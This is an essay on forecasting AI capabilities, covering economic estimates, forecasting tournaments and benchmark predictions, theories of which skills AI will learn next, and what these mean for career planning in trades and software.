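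Those other numbers also describe the AI of a particular time, however. The cost savings come from early evidence on tools that helped people work faster. An AI system that did the whole task by itself could save most of the labour cost. The share worth automating comes from computer vision, and would rise if AI became cheaper or easier to adapt to a new job. A forecaster who holds all three numbers at their early values is assuming that AI's skills, reliability and price will stay roughly where they were. (Hulten's theorem is most accurate for small changes, so the last row is only a rough guide.)

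Acemoglu can reasonably reply that new skills take time to affect the economy. Suppose that companies adopt each new use of AI at a steady pace over ten years. If the exposed share doubles from 20% to 40% halfway through the decade, companies will have adopted only half of the new uses by the end, and the gain would be about 1.0% instead of 1.4%. If the share doubles in the eighth year, the gain would be only about 0.8%.

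Acemoglu also considered tasks that AI had yet to learn. In the paper's summary, which Marginal Revolution quotes, he argues that even 0.71% may be too high, because the early evidence comes from tasks that are easy to learn. Some of AI's later effects would come from harder tasks, where the right decision depends on context and there is no objective measure of success to learn from. This is the same argument as the one about verifiable tasks, and it gives a reason to expect new skills to bring smaller savings. MIT also notes that new applications of AI may emerge that the estimate doesn't include.

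The critique *Contra Acemoglu on AI* argues that the paper claims to cover all of AI's economic effects but sets aside the most important ones at the start. That is an objection to how people use the number. The 0.7% figure may turn out to be about right as an estimate of what language models like those of 2023 would do for costs, but using it to forecast what AI will do by 2034 assumes that nothing important will be added to the list. The method doesn't require that assumption. Penn Wharton Budget Model's *Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* reused Acemoglu's framework in September 2025 and also tried a wider range of affected occupations.

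### The 2022 forecasting tournament

Essays and economic estimates rarely state probabilities, so they are hard to score. In 2022, however, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament asked 169 people for probabilities. Some were experts in fields such as AI, and others were "superforecasters", who have strong records of predicting world events. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports on the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that now have answers.

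Four of them were about AI's performance on difficult tests. The table shows the probability each group gave to the actual outcome. QuALITY tests whether a model can answer questions about long passages of text.

| Test | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
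| Score reached on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

An outcome with a 2.3% probability will sometimes happen, so the Olympiad result alone would prove little. Four surprises in the same direction are harder to blame on bad luck, but they are not four separate mistakes, because the same general improvement in language models raised all the scores.

Both groups expected too little of AI, but they were not pessimistic about technology in general. They expected far too much of green energy, including carbon capture, which requires building large plants. The experts' median forecast was that machines would be capturing 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air by 2024, and the superforecasters' was 0.32 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million.

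The Forecasting Research Institute also compared people's forecasts with two simple rules, predicting no change (zeroth-order extrapolation) and extending the current trend (first-order extrapolation). Individual forecasters didn't beat either rule. The median forecast may have done slightly better than the no-change rule, but it did no better than extending the trend.

This result supports the new-skills forecast less than it appears to. The comparison covers questions on nuclear weapons, energy and disease as well as AI, and both rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen. The no-change rule would have failed on all four AI tests. It succeeded elsewhere because much of the world stays the same from year to year.

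### Steinhardt's contests

Jacob Steinhardt's research group had started a smaller contest a year earlier, in August 2021, with prizes for predicting the best scores AI would achieve on four benchmarks by June of each year up to 2025. The best score at the time on MATH, a collection of school competition problems, was 6.9%. The forecasters predicted 12.7% for June 2022, but the actual score was 50.3%.

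The forecasters also predicted 57.1% on MMLU, where the result was about 68%. Both results were far out in the tails of their probability distributions. Progress was somewhat faster than they expected at recognising actions in short videos, and somewhat slower at classifying pictures that someone had altered to fool the model. That fourth test is a useful exception because it measured whether AI could do an existing task more dependably.

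Some of the failure was due to the contest itself. The website limited how much uncertainty forecasters could express, and the 50.3% result came out on the day the forecasts fell due. If it had come out a day later, the forecasters would have looked much better on MATH for 2022.

The website's limits don't fully explain the low forecasts. Steinhardt separately paid a respected group of forecasters about $2,500 to predict MATH scores for 2026, using software without those limits. AI's score in June 2022 was already at about the 75th percentile of their forecast for 2026. In 2021, Steinhardt himself had been surprised that the contest's forecasters expected more than 50% by 2025, and at least one person had told his group that the benchmark was pointless because it was so far beyond what models could do.

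Forecasts made after that jump were much more accurate. In July 2022 Steinhardt published his own predictions for the following June. The MATH result was 69.6%, slightly below his median, at the 41st percentile of his distribution. The MMLU result was at the 66th percentile. Forecasts on the public site Metaculus were about as accurate as his, but the paid contest's forecasters again predicted far too low a score on MMLU.

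The difference between the two years fits Erdil's view that trends are a better guide once AI can do a task at some minimal level. In 2021 the forecasters had only a few low scores on MATH and had to predict whether the skill would appear at all, which was the hard part. A year later they had a model that solved half the problems, and they could reason about what a larger model or more mathematical training would add.

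### The 2025 survey

By 2025 many forecasters had learned to expect rapid gains. The AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, asked 421 people to predict what AI's scores and some of its wider effects would be at the end of that year. Epoch AI compared their median forecasts with the results.

| Benchmark | Score at the start | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems; 1 matches a human expert baseline) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
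| SWE-bench Verified (repairing software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (operating a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

The median forecasts were close on RE-Bench and FrontierMath, fairly close on two others and 20 points too low on Cybench. Predicting no change would have been less accurate on all five. This is true even when starting from the higher scores of o3, which OpenAI announced just as the survey was opening. On SWE-bench Verified, for example, o3 scored 71.7%, 9 points below the final score, while the median forecast was 7 points above it.

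The near-perfect forecast for FrontierMath was partly luck. Forecasts made before o3's result came out were about 30% too low, and those made afterwards were about 10% too high. These errors largely cancelled out in the combined median.

The participants were not typical, since most had some experience in AI and half expected that by 2030 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. But those who expected such machines after 2030 were just as accurate on the benchmarks, so the group did not do well merely because optimists were forecasting in a good year for AI.

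The forecasters were less accurate on questions that weren't about benchmarks. They expected the combined annualized revenue of three leading AI companies to reach $16 billion, and it reached $30.4 billion. They expected 2% of Americans to name computers or technology as the country's most important problem, and about 0.6% did.

One of these questions was whether OpenAI would raise, from medium to high, its rating of the risk that its models could help people make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. This came close to being a question about a new skill. The median forecast was 30%, and OpenAI did raise the rating. According to Epoch AI, many forecasters had reasoned, probably correctly, that models would not invent truly new threats. But they had not expected models to give meaningful help to people with only basic training, and such help was enough for the higher rating. The forecasters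 had a list of the abilities that would qualify, but concentrated on the least likely one.

### Skills that arrived late

People who expected new skills have made equally serious mistakes. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man could. In 1985 computers could not reliably recognise a cat in a photograph, and as of 2026 they still can't do all human work.

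Simon was right that AI would gain some skills but wrong about when. In 1958 he and Allen Newell predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would prove an important new theorem. A computer beat the world champion in 1997, 29 years after the deadline, and AI now proves important theorems. Being right eventually would not have helped anyone who planned a career around Simon's dates. A forecast at the time that AI would gain very few useful skills in the next twenty years would have been much closer to the truth.

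Forecasters can infer only a limited amount from the gains since 2020, because AI has gone through decades in which it gained few skills that ordinary people could use. The main reason to think the present is different is that the causes of the recent gains are known and still at work. Simon, by contrast, had a few programs that solved puzzles and proved simple theorems, and no long record of improvement to extrapolate from.

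Extrapolating from slow progress can also mislead. Erdil recalls that in 2012 the economist Robin Hanson asked AI experts how far their fields had moved towards human ability in the previous twenty years. At the rate they reported, AI would need a century or more to reach it. This was a first-order forecast, like the ones that later worked well for benchmarks, but it came just as deep learning began to change the rate of progress.

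In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, said that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would obviously outperform them within five years, though he added that it might take ten. Ten years have now passed, and hospitals still employ and train radiologists.

Hinton was partly right about the skill. Within a few years, researchers had systems that matched specialists at spotting particular conditions on particular kinds of scan. But radiologists do much more than check scans for one condition. They also notice things nobody asked about and advise other doctors. To use such systems, hospitals also need approval from regulators and someone to take responsibility for mistakes. Hinton later said he had been speaking only about analysing images, and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

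A more careful statement he made the same year has held up better. Agrawal and colleagues quote him as saying that deep learning would probably beat existing methods at any prediction problem with plenty of data. That statement was about a kind of task, while his claim about radiologists went wrong because he extended it from one task to a whole occupation.

Driverless cars have repeatedly taken longer to develop than forecast. In 2016 Elon Musk said a Tesla would drive itself across the United States by the end of 2017. In 2019 he expected more than a million Teslas that could work as driverless taxis by the following year. Neither happened on time.

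Even people who underestimated how many skills AI would gain were too optimistic about how soon it would master driving. Frey and Osborne thought in 2013 that detailed maps had greatly simplified navigation. The Toronto economists thought that engineers had overcome the main difficulty by having AI predict what a human driver would do.

Forecasts of driverless cars were wrong mostly about reliability. A car can complete an impressive demonstration and still be far less reliable than it must be to drive without a person at the wheel. Suppose a system makes a dangerous mistake every 10,000 miles and needs to improve to one every 500,000. That is a 50-fold improvement, or between five and six doublings. At the rate METR estimated for Tesla's software, one doubling in about 20 months, it would take more than nine years.

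The company Waymo has carried passengers without a driver in Phoenix since 2020, and now does so in several other American cities. Adoption is slower than the technology alone would allow, because a taxi company has to buy cars, prepare for each city and satisfy regulators. Most of the people who gave early dates were therefore right that AI could learn to drive, but wrong about when it would become reliable enough and how quickly it would spread.

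A task can also be automated without AI gaining the skill it seems to require. Electric lighting replaced lamplighters by removing the need to climb lamp posts. As Frey and Osborne point out, nobody replaced them with robots that could carry ladders and climb. Similarly, warehouse robots navigated for years by reading stickers on the floor. Workers who rely on AI being bad at part of their job are also relying on employers not to rearrange the job to avoid that part.

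These famous mistakes are a biased sample of past forecasts, so they don't show how often forecasters were too optimistic or too cautious. People remember Simon and Hinton because their predictions were bold and wrong, but tend to forget a cautious expert who was wrong about mathematics unless a contest kept a record.

### Which skills become forecasting questions

The contests avoid that problem by recording every forecast, but their choice of questions is also selective. Nearly all those about AI's abilities concern existing tests, which cover tasks that somebody had already thought of, found a way to mark and judged worth measuring. Forecasters predicted how quickly the scores would rise, which is a question about the level of performance. They were predicting whether AI would gain a new skill only when the starting score was close to zero, as with MATH in 2021.

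None of the three contests included a question about whether AI would be able to run a small shop, choose good experiments or find its way around an unfamiliar office. Forecasters who expect new skills will look better than they should if benchmark designers favour tasks that they expect AI to learn soon, and worse than they should if the designers overlook skills that nobody imagined. Ajeya Cotra, who came third in the 2025 survey, reduced the dependence on existing tests by naming ten tasks for 2026 in advance.

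Broader questions are harder to score. One in the 2022 tournament was whether AI will be able to do anything people can by 2030. The organisers could find no agreed test for this, so the answer depends on whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom affirms that such an AI exists. The experts put the chance at 9% and the superforecasters at 1%.

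## What can be predicted about which skills come next

A student choosing between accountancy and plumbing needs to know which of the two AI will learn first, not just that it will learn something new. To predict the order, forecasters can look at how close a task is to AI's present skills, how easily someone can check the result, how much training data exists, how much developers want to fix a particular weakness, and what smaller models can already do.

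### Closeness to present skills

AI might next learn the tasks most similar to those it already does. Training on one task sometimes helps with a related one, as practice at combining string functions helped with Countdown puzzles. But similarity is most useful for predicting success at longer or harder versions of a familiar task, which many people would count as improvement at an old skill.

For other tasks, similarity is hard to judge, and people tend to rely on how alike two tasks look. One of the studies behind Acemoglu's estimate treated jobs that need scientific skills as harder to automate with language models. Erdil argued the opposite in March 2025, because the human brain has especially efficient methods for seeing and moving but not for science. AI's mathematical discoveries in 2026 and its gains at choosing experiments favour Erdil's view, though both come from fields where a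 computer can score much of the work.

### Cheap checking

*Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, by Jason Wei, argues that the easier a task is to check, the easier it is to train AI to do it, and that AI will eventually do every task that is both possible and easy to check. A sudoku, for example, is easy to check even though it takes a long time to solve. Wei contrasts this with a diet of only bison and broccoli, which anyone can propose but which would take years to test for its effects on health.

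Quick and accurate marking helps because it allows more rounds of reinforcement learning and makes each round more useful. Wei lists five conditions that make a task easy to check. The table applies them to one of his examples, finding the smallest hexagon that can hold 11 hexagons of a fixed size, and to two tasks that AI does badly.

| Condition | Hexagon puzzle | Planning a company's strategy | Rewiring a house |
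|---|---|---|---|
| People agree on what a good result is | Yes | Often not | Mostly |
| A check takes seconds | Yes | No, it can take years | For some faults |
| Many checks can run at once | Yes | No | Only with many robots |
| The check closely matches quality | Yes | No, luck matters too | Partly, since some faults stay hidden |
| The check can rank results | Yes | Roughly | Roughly |

Google's AlphaEvolve works on problems like the hexagon puzzle by proposing many solutions, scoring them and building on the best. Wei points out that a scientist may need only one good answer to one problem, so the method that finds it doesn't have to work on other problems. AI can therefore solve a famous problem this way without gaining a new skill.

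As evidence for the rule, Wei notes that nearly all popular benchmarks of the past ten years meet the first four conditions, and that AI has solved most of those benchmarks. Researchers choose benchmarks partly because they are easy to mark, which weakens this evidence. The rule also can't be used to predict when AI will master a task. Leading models still struggled in 2024 to say whether two lines cross once or twice, though the answer is very easy to check. People can also change a task's place in the order by making it easier to check, for example by writing an answer key or a set of tests.

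Better evidence comes from comparing tasks of similar length. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) estimates that time horizons are about 20 times longer on software tasks that are easy to check and need no new ideas than on METR's tasks. Redwood, which studies AI safety, had expected a ratio of about four and now considers more than 100 plausible. METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, and 20 times that is 240 hours, or six working weeks. Redwood itself estimated a horizon of between a month and several years for March 2026 at a 50% success rate, but thought the horizon at 90% was much shorter.

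The estimate rests partly on trials with a few large projects. On two pieces of software that would take people 3 to 30 years to write, AI agents did what looked like 3 to 12 months' worth of work, though the code was poor. On an AI research problem where others had already found the easy improvements, the agents made a few days' to a little over a week's worth of progress. There they mostly lacked good ideas and chose badly among the ones they had. Redwood did not disclose the tasks, so outsiders can't repeat the trials.

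Redwood's explanation is that easy checking helps in two ways. Developers can use the checks in training, and the finished model can write tests and fix whatever fails, so it doesn't have to get everything right the first time. Redwood thinks the second benefit matters more. Tasks that only the developers can check, using an answer key the model never sees, are closer in difficulty to tasks that nobody can check easily than to tasks the model can check. Forecasters should therefore ask whether the AI could tell that it had failed.

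### Training data and Moravec's paradox

Computers could multiply ten-digit numbers in the 1950s, but they didn't match people at outlining the cats in a photograph until the 2010s. Moravec's paradox, named after the robotics researcher Hans Moravec, is that formal reasoning is easy for computers and hard for people, while the reverse is true of seeing and moving. Moravec argued that this is because evolution has had hundreds of millions of years to perfect seeing and moving, and very little time to work on abstract thought.

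*Moravec's paradox and its implications* (Erdil, 2024) makes the explanation more precise. The brain has about 100 trillion connections, so recording the strength of each one would take roughly 100 terabytes, but the human genome holds less than a gigabyte. Genes can therefore specify how a brain learns, but are too small to specify what an adult brain knows. Evolution would have improved that learning most for skills that are old and important for survival. AI should catch up sooner on newer skills, especially where it can train on far more data than a person encounters in a lifetime.

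Erdil also suggests that the newer skills are the ones at which people differ most, because evolution has made nearly everyone good at the old ones. A large gap between typical and top performers, as in mathematical research, is therefore a sign that AI will learn the task relatively early.

In December 2024 Erdil expected AI to automate at least parts of mathematics, scientific research, software engineering, digital art, novel writing and senior management before the work of car mechanics, plumbers and surgeons. He left teachers and pharmacists out of the later group because their work, though done in person, doesn't require much dexterity.

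Progress in software and mathematics since then fits the forecast, but it fits Wei's rule equally well. Novels are a better test, because there is plenty of text to learn from and no easy way to check quality. In August 2026 Ajeya Cotra still described AI agents' writing as poor. That is one person's opinion, but it suggests that abundant data isn't enough when quality is hard to check.

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton University, rejects Moravec's paradox. In *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, published by AI as Normal Technology, he argues that nobody has tested it. A fair test would include tasks that are easy for both people and computers, such as noughts and crosses, and tasks that are hard for both, such as predicting share prices. Researchers rarely discuss either kind, because the easy tasks are dull and the hard ones seem hopeless. Suppose 100 tasks were divided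 equally among the four combinations of easy or hard for people and easy or hard for computers. Human and computer difficulty would be unrelated, but anyone who ignored the 50 tasks that were easy for both or hard for both would find that every remaining task was easy for one and hard for the other.

Narayanan also objects that the paradox has already failed once. Computer vision was a standard example of a task expected to stay hard, until deep learning brought a breakthrough in about 2012. Seeing is also far older than language, yet AI became good at recognising objects years before it could hold a conversation. Erdil's version can explain this by the supply of labelled photographs, but then the prediction depends mostly on the available data, and evolution adds little to it.

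### Erdil's estimate from the human brain

Forecasters have no trend to extend for a task that every current model fails. For such tasks, Erdil starts from the fact that the brain can do them and asks what a machine would need to do the same. The brain performs the equivalent of about 10^15 calculations a second. A person has lived about a billion seconds by 30, so the brain's training takes about 10^15 × 10^9 = 10^24 calculations. Developers first used that much computation to train a model in about 2023, and for most tasks they also have at least as much data as a person sees.

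On this view, AI systems lack a learning method as good as the brain's. Evolution found one, and physical limits imply that its search took far fewer than 10^45 calculations. Erdil estimates that developers' own search had used between 10^26 and 10^30 calculations in total by March 2025, and he expects that total to grow a thousandfold by 2030. He doesn't know how much more searching is needed, so he treats each further tenfold increase up to 10^45 as equally likely to be the one that succeeds. From 10^30 there are 15 such steps, and a thousandfold increase covers three of them, so the chance of success by 2030 is 3/15, or 20%. He halves this to 10% to allow for errors in the model.

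The result depends on where the range starts and ends. The table shows the chance before halving, including for two upper limits lower than Erdil's.

| Calculations spent so far | Upper limit | Chance by 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| 10^26 | 10^45 | 16% |
| 10^30 | 10^45 | 20% |
| 10^30 | 10^40 | 30% |
| 10^30 | 10^36 | 50% |

Treating the steps as equally likely reflects ignorance, and a researcher with good ideas may need to search far less than evolution did. Erdil thinks the true chance is well above 10%, because developers can use more computing power to make up for a worse learning method. The estimate is most useful as an argument against assuming that a skill is decades away just because every model scores zero. It concerns human-level AI in general, so any prediction about the order of skills has to be based on differences in data and in how well the brain does each task.

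### The weakness that blocks use

Developers' choices also affect the order. Wharton professor Ethan Mollick argues in One Useful Thing's *The Shape of AI* that a system is only as useful as its worst part. In one of his examples, researchers used GPT-4.1 to reproduce and update 12 Cochrane reviews (thorough summaries of medical studies) in two days, a job that would ordinarily take about 12 years of work. But the model couldn't email a study's authors to ask for unpublished data, so the job still needed an expert.

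The historian Thomas Hughes used the term "reverse salient" for a single problem that holds back a whole technology. Mollick expects AI companies to concentrate on such problems, and expects each solution to make several uses possible at once. In his example, language models had been able to choose a slide's content for more than a year, but they had to build slides by writing code, and the results were dull. Once Google's image generator, Nano Banana Pro, could draw legible text, Google's software could produce each slide as a picture.

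A forecaster can apply this by listing what AI still lacks for a job it can nearly do. If one missing ability blocks many valuable jobs, developers will probably work on it, but they may not succeed. For example, models don't permanently learn from the tasks they do, and Mollick reports that memory has improved very little although many companies are trying to fix it. Some obstacles have nothing to do with AI's abilities. A company that finds drug candidates ten times faster still has to recruit patients and wait for trial results.

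### Predicting from smaller models

Experiments are the remaining way to predict which skills come next. In 2024 two groups tried to predict what large models could do from the behaviour of smaller ones.

Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, studied tasks on which a small model does no better than chance. They described a model's score with the formula

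score = *B* + *A* × max(*E* − *L*, 0)

where *L* is the model's pretraining loss and *B* is roughly the score from guessing. The score stays at *B* until the loss falls below *E*, and then rises. A forecaster wants to know *E* before any model has reached it.

The researchers fine-tuned small models, meaning they gave them extra training on the task itself. The more examples they used, the weaker a model could be and still begin to improve. They measured how *E* changed with the number of examples, fitted a curve, and extended it down to the handful of examples that fit in a prompt. This gave a prediction for models that had not been fine-tuned.

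The researchers fitted the curve on a model with 3 billion parameters and checked it against models with 7 and 13 billion. On all four benchmarks, the prediction fell within the margin they had set. They also left out their stronger models to test how early the method would have worked. For MMLU and a set of school mathematics problems, they could predict the skill using models trained with about a quarter of the compute at which it appeared. For tests of common sense and grammar, they needed models trained with about half. If developers quadrupled training compute every year, that would be about a year's warning for the first two benchmarks and six months' for the others.

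Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, collected scores for 77 published models instead of training new ones. They found that three underlying quantities accounted for about 97% of the variation in scores. Within a family of similar models, these quantities rose by a roughly constant amount each time training compute doubled. The researchers then fitted an S-shaped curve relating the quantities to scores on harder tasks. Using only models weaker than GPT-3.5, they accurately predicted how well GPT-4 would work as an agent, and found that programming ability mattered most to that performance.

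These successes may not carry over to other tasks, or even to the same task in another experiment. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, the review that found smooth improvement on only 18 of 46 tasks, also compared two sets of experiments that shared ten tasks. One was CommonsenseQA, the common-sense test that Snell and colleagues used. Scores on it improved predictably in one set of experiments, but in the other, which offered fewer answer choices, scores rose and fell as the models got better at predicting text.

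Developers' methods have also changed since 2024. Snell and colleagues' prediction depends on pretraining loss, which doesn't reflect gains from reinforcement learning. They also warned that fine-tuning might be less informative about agents, which must combine many skills. A base model's rare successes may now be a better early sign of a new skill, but forecasters can find them only on tasks that someone can grade.

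### Ajeya Cotra's ten tasks

In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra tested the new-skills forecast more directly by naming ten tasks in the newsletter Planned Obsolescence that AI almost certainly could not yet do. Cotra gave five of them about an 80% chance of being achieved by 31 December and the other five about 20%. Cotra (2026) scored all ten as of 13 August in *Hurtling through 2026*.

| Field | Task | Chance given in January | Cotra's view in August |
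|---|---|---|---|
| Playing games | Play Pokémon or a similar game as well as a ten-year-old | 80% | Done |
| Playing games | Win at Slay the Spire 2, a new strategy game, about as often as a top player | 20% | Not done |
| Logistics | Organise a child's birthday party for about 20 guests | 80% | Unclear |
| Logistics | Organise a wedding for 100 guests | 20% | Far from done |
| Video | Make a coherent four-minute video with two characters | 80% | Not yet, but on track |
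| Video | Make a film of more than ten minutes that could pass for a festival entry | 20% | Not yet, but possible this year |
| Designing games | Make a simple story game with two hours of play | 80% | Probably done |
| Designing games | Make an excellent text game with ten hours of play | 20% | Not done |
| Mathematics | Solve the hardest problem in the 2026 Mathematical Olympiad | 80% | Done |
| Mathematics | Write a paper from scratch that a top journal or conference could publish | 20% | Ambiguous, but "beaten in spirit" |

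The January odds implied that AI would reach about five of the ten milestones by the end of the year, or about three by mid-August if successes came steadily. Cotra counted two as done, one as probably done and one as ambiguous, which is close to that pace. Cotra's impression, though, was that milestones were arriving 30–50% faster than expected.

The differences between fields are more informative. AI was well ahead of the forecast in mathematics, a little ahead in playing and designing games, and roughly on track in logistics and video. It was still far from being able to plan a wedding. In Planned Obsolescence, Cotra reasoned that companies had every incentive to offer this service, that news of the first success would have spread, and that a real project of this size would expose agents' poor reliability and judgement.

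Later events widened the gap. The autumn's proofs left no doubt about AI's mathematical ability, but mathematicians were still struggling to turn the largest of them into something readable, so it is harder to judge whether AI can produce a publishable paper. In December, Konsel-Taylor (2026) still advised couples planning weddings, in *AI can plan your dream event*, to use AI for ideas and leave the final decisions to people. The article describes no test of an AI planner, but it cites a September survey in which one in six travellers who had used AI recommendations had been sent to a place or activity that didn't exist.

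How easily results can be checked explains this pattern best. A computer can check a proof repeatedly, but a wedding plan is tested only once, after months of dealing with suppliers. Similarity to present skills explains the pattern less well. Cotra thought that AI had every skill needed to organise a birthday party, including writing invitations and tracking replies, yet could find no case of an agent organising one. Perhaps an agent could do it but nobody had gone to the trouble and expense of setting one up.

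Ten tasks that one person chose aren't enough to show which guide is best. Cotra chose them partly because they were easy to specify, which also makes them easier for AI. Two AI models helped with the scoring and disagreed about the party. The August version of the Slay the Spire task also compared AI with a top player who had 50 hours' practice, a limit missing from the January version.

Cotra's forecast of a 24-hour time horizon did worse than the list of tasks, and already looked too low by early March. By then, Claude Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of METR's 19 longest software tasks at least once, and Planned Obsolescence (2026) raised the guess to more than 100 hours. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) found in October that superforecasters, AI experts and the public had all underestimated AI progress over the previous 18 months. In Cotra's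 case the forecast of an existing skill failed first, although Erdil trusts trends more for existing skills than for new ones.

### Skilled manual work by robots

Dickens writes in Philosophical Multicore that he wouldn't be surprised if robot electricians were better than the best human electricians by 2029, but he gives no data on robots. People who expect AI to take over programming often advise programmers to learn a trade, and Dickens asks how they know that robots won't take over the trades too. Erdil's order puts plumbers and mechanics after software engineers and researchers, but it doesn't include the length of the gap.

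The guides to which skills come next give very different predictions for different parts of an electrician's work. Reading a wiring diagram, finding the right regulation and working out a fault from a description are close to what language models already do, but pulling a cable through an old wall is not.

Checking is possible but slow. A robot that needs ten minutes for each attempt can make 144 attempts in a day. If a program's tests take five seconds, one computer can run them more than 17,000 times in a day, and renting another computer is easier than building another robot. Wei thinks this difference in speed is why progress has been so much faster in the digital world than in the physical one. A failed attempt can also damage the robot or the house. Practising in a simulated house would help, but only to the extent that it behaves like a real house.

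Training data for physical skills is also scarce, since the internet holds far more text than recordings of what an electrician's hands feel. Smaller models don't help much in predicting when these skills will arrive, because robotics lacks good benchmarks, as Erdil found in 2025. Only the developers' incentive clearly favours an early arrival. Mollick names physical action as one of the bottlenecks that AI companies may be working to remove.

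Whether 2029 is plausible depends on which trend robots follow. If their performance doubled about every 20 months, the rate METR estimated for Tesla's driving software, it would improve about fourfold between August 2026 and the end of 2029. If it doubled every four months, as AI's performance at software has, it would improve about a thousandfold. Driving is the closer comparison, because it also takes place in the physical world and a mistake can kill somebody. At that rate, 2029 looks early unless robots are already within a factor of four of the reliability an electrician needs.

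A breakthrough could overturn that estimate, as one did for computer vision. Narayanan doubts that AI will soon be superhuman at open-ended reasoning, but he calls it "false comfort" to assume that robots will improve slowly. Robots still have to be built before they can replace workers, however. In January 2026 Planned Obsolescence put the number of humanoid robots being made at only about 10,000, while the United States alone has hundreds of thousands of electricians. A trade is therefore a reasonable choice for someone worried about the next few years, but the guides give much less assurance about a 40-year career.

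### Planning when the order is unknown

Dickens is doubtful about projects that give AI the work it is good at now and reserve the rest for people. If such a project takes several years, he expects new models to make its methods of using AI obsolete, and AI to become much better at the work reserved for people.

His example is the "LLM whisperers" of 2023, who could word a request so that a language model gave a better answer than most people could get, a skill some people worked hard to learn. Within a couple of years, models responded well enough to ordinary requests that special wording brought little advantage. The example is good evidence that methods of using AI go out of date quickly, but weaker evidence that AI will take over work that people had reserved for themselves, such as dealing with clients.

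Narayanan recommends almost the opposite in *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), a keynote to a machine-learning conference published in AI as Normal Technology. He describes people in Silicon Valley who are trying to get rich before their skills become worthless. He thinks AI will mostly amplify what people can do, which would make this the best time in history to learn skills that complement it. Anyone who spends these years only on making money would miss that chance.

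Software engineering is Narayanan's main example. He divides the work into deciding what to build, writing the code, and delivering software that somebody understands and can answer for. Writing code was perhaps a third of the work. If AI makes that third ten times faster and changes nothing else, a project that took 30 days takes 21, so the engineer becomes about 1.4 times as productive. His group also measured agents' reliability, including whether they succeed at the same task every time and can tell when they have failed. Over about two years, accuracy rose dramatically, but reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points.

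As AI takes over more of the building, Narayanan expects people to spend more time evaluating the results and deciding what is worth building, and he thinks evaluation is very hard to automate. This is the weakest part of the argument because it treats one half of the job as safe for people, which Dickens warns against. AI may still acquire judgement later than coding, but METR's tests and TasteVal show that models are already getting better at designing evaluations and choosing experiments.

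Narayanan's better argument is that a new ability takes a long time to change a job. Factories took about 40 years to reorganise around electric power, and the number of radiologists has grown since Hinton said hospitals should stop training them. A skill can keep its value for years after AI can match it in a test, because employers also need reliability, permission from regulators and someone to hold responsible. Dickens's warning applies most strongly where these requirements don't slow adoption, as in a research project that a small team can reorganise in a week.

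How long a skill takes to learn also matters. Suppose a skill has a 15% chance each year of losing its value to AI. Someone who spends a month learning it will very probably get some use from it, but someone who starts a four-year apprenticeship has only a 52% chance that it will still be valuable at the end. If the yearly chance is 5%, that figure rises to 81%. Nobody knows the right number for any trade, but by this calculation short courses are a better choice than long ones for skills that are more likely to be automated early because the work is easy to check and data is plentiful.

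Narayanan's habits partly answer Dickens's objection. He spends about ten hours a week learning new subjects and new ways of working with AI, so he doesn't depend on any one method lasting. A charity that uses AI to analyse interviews and staff to conduct them could similarly plan six months at a time and test a new model on a few practice interviews before renewing each plan. If the model does them well, the charity can move its staff to other work before it has hired and trained more interviewers.
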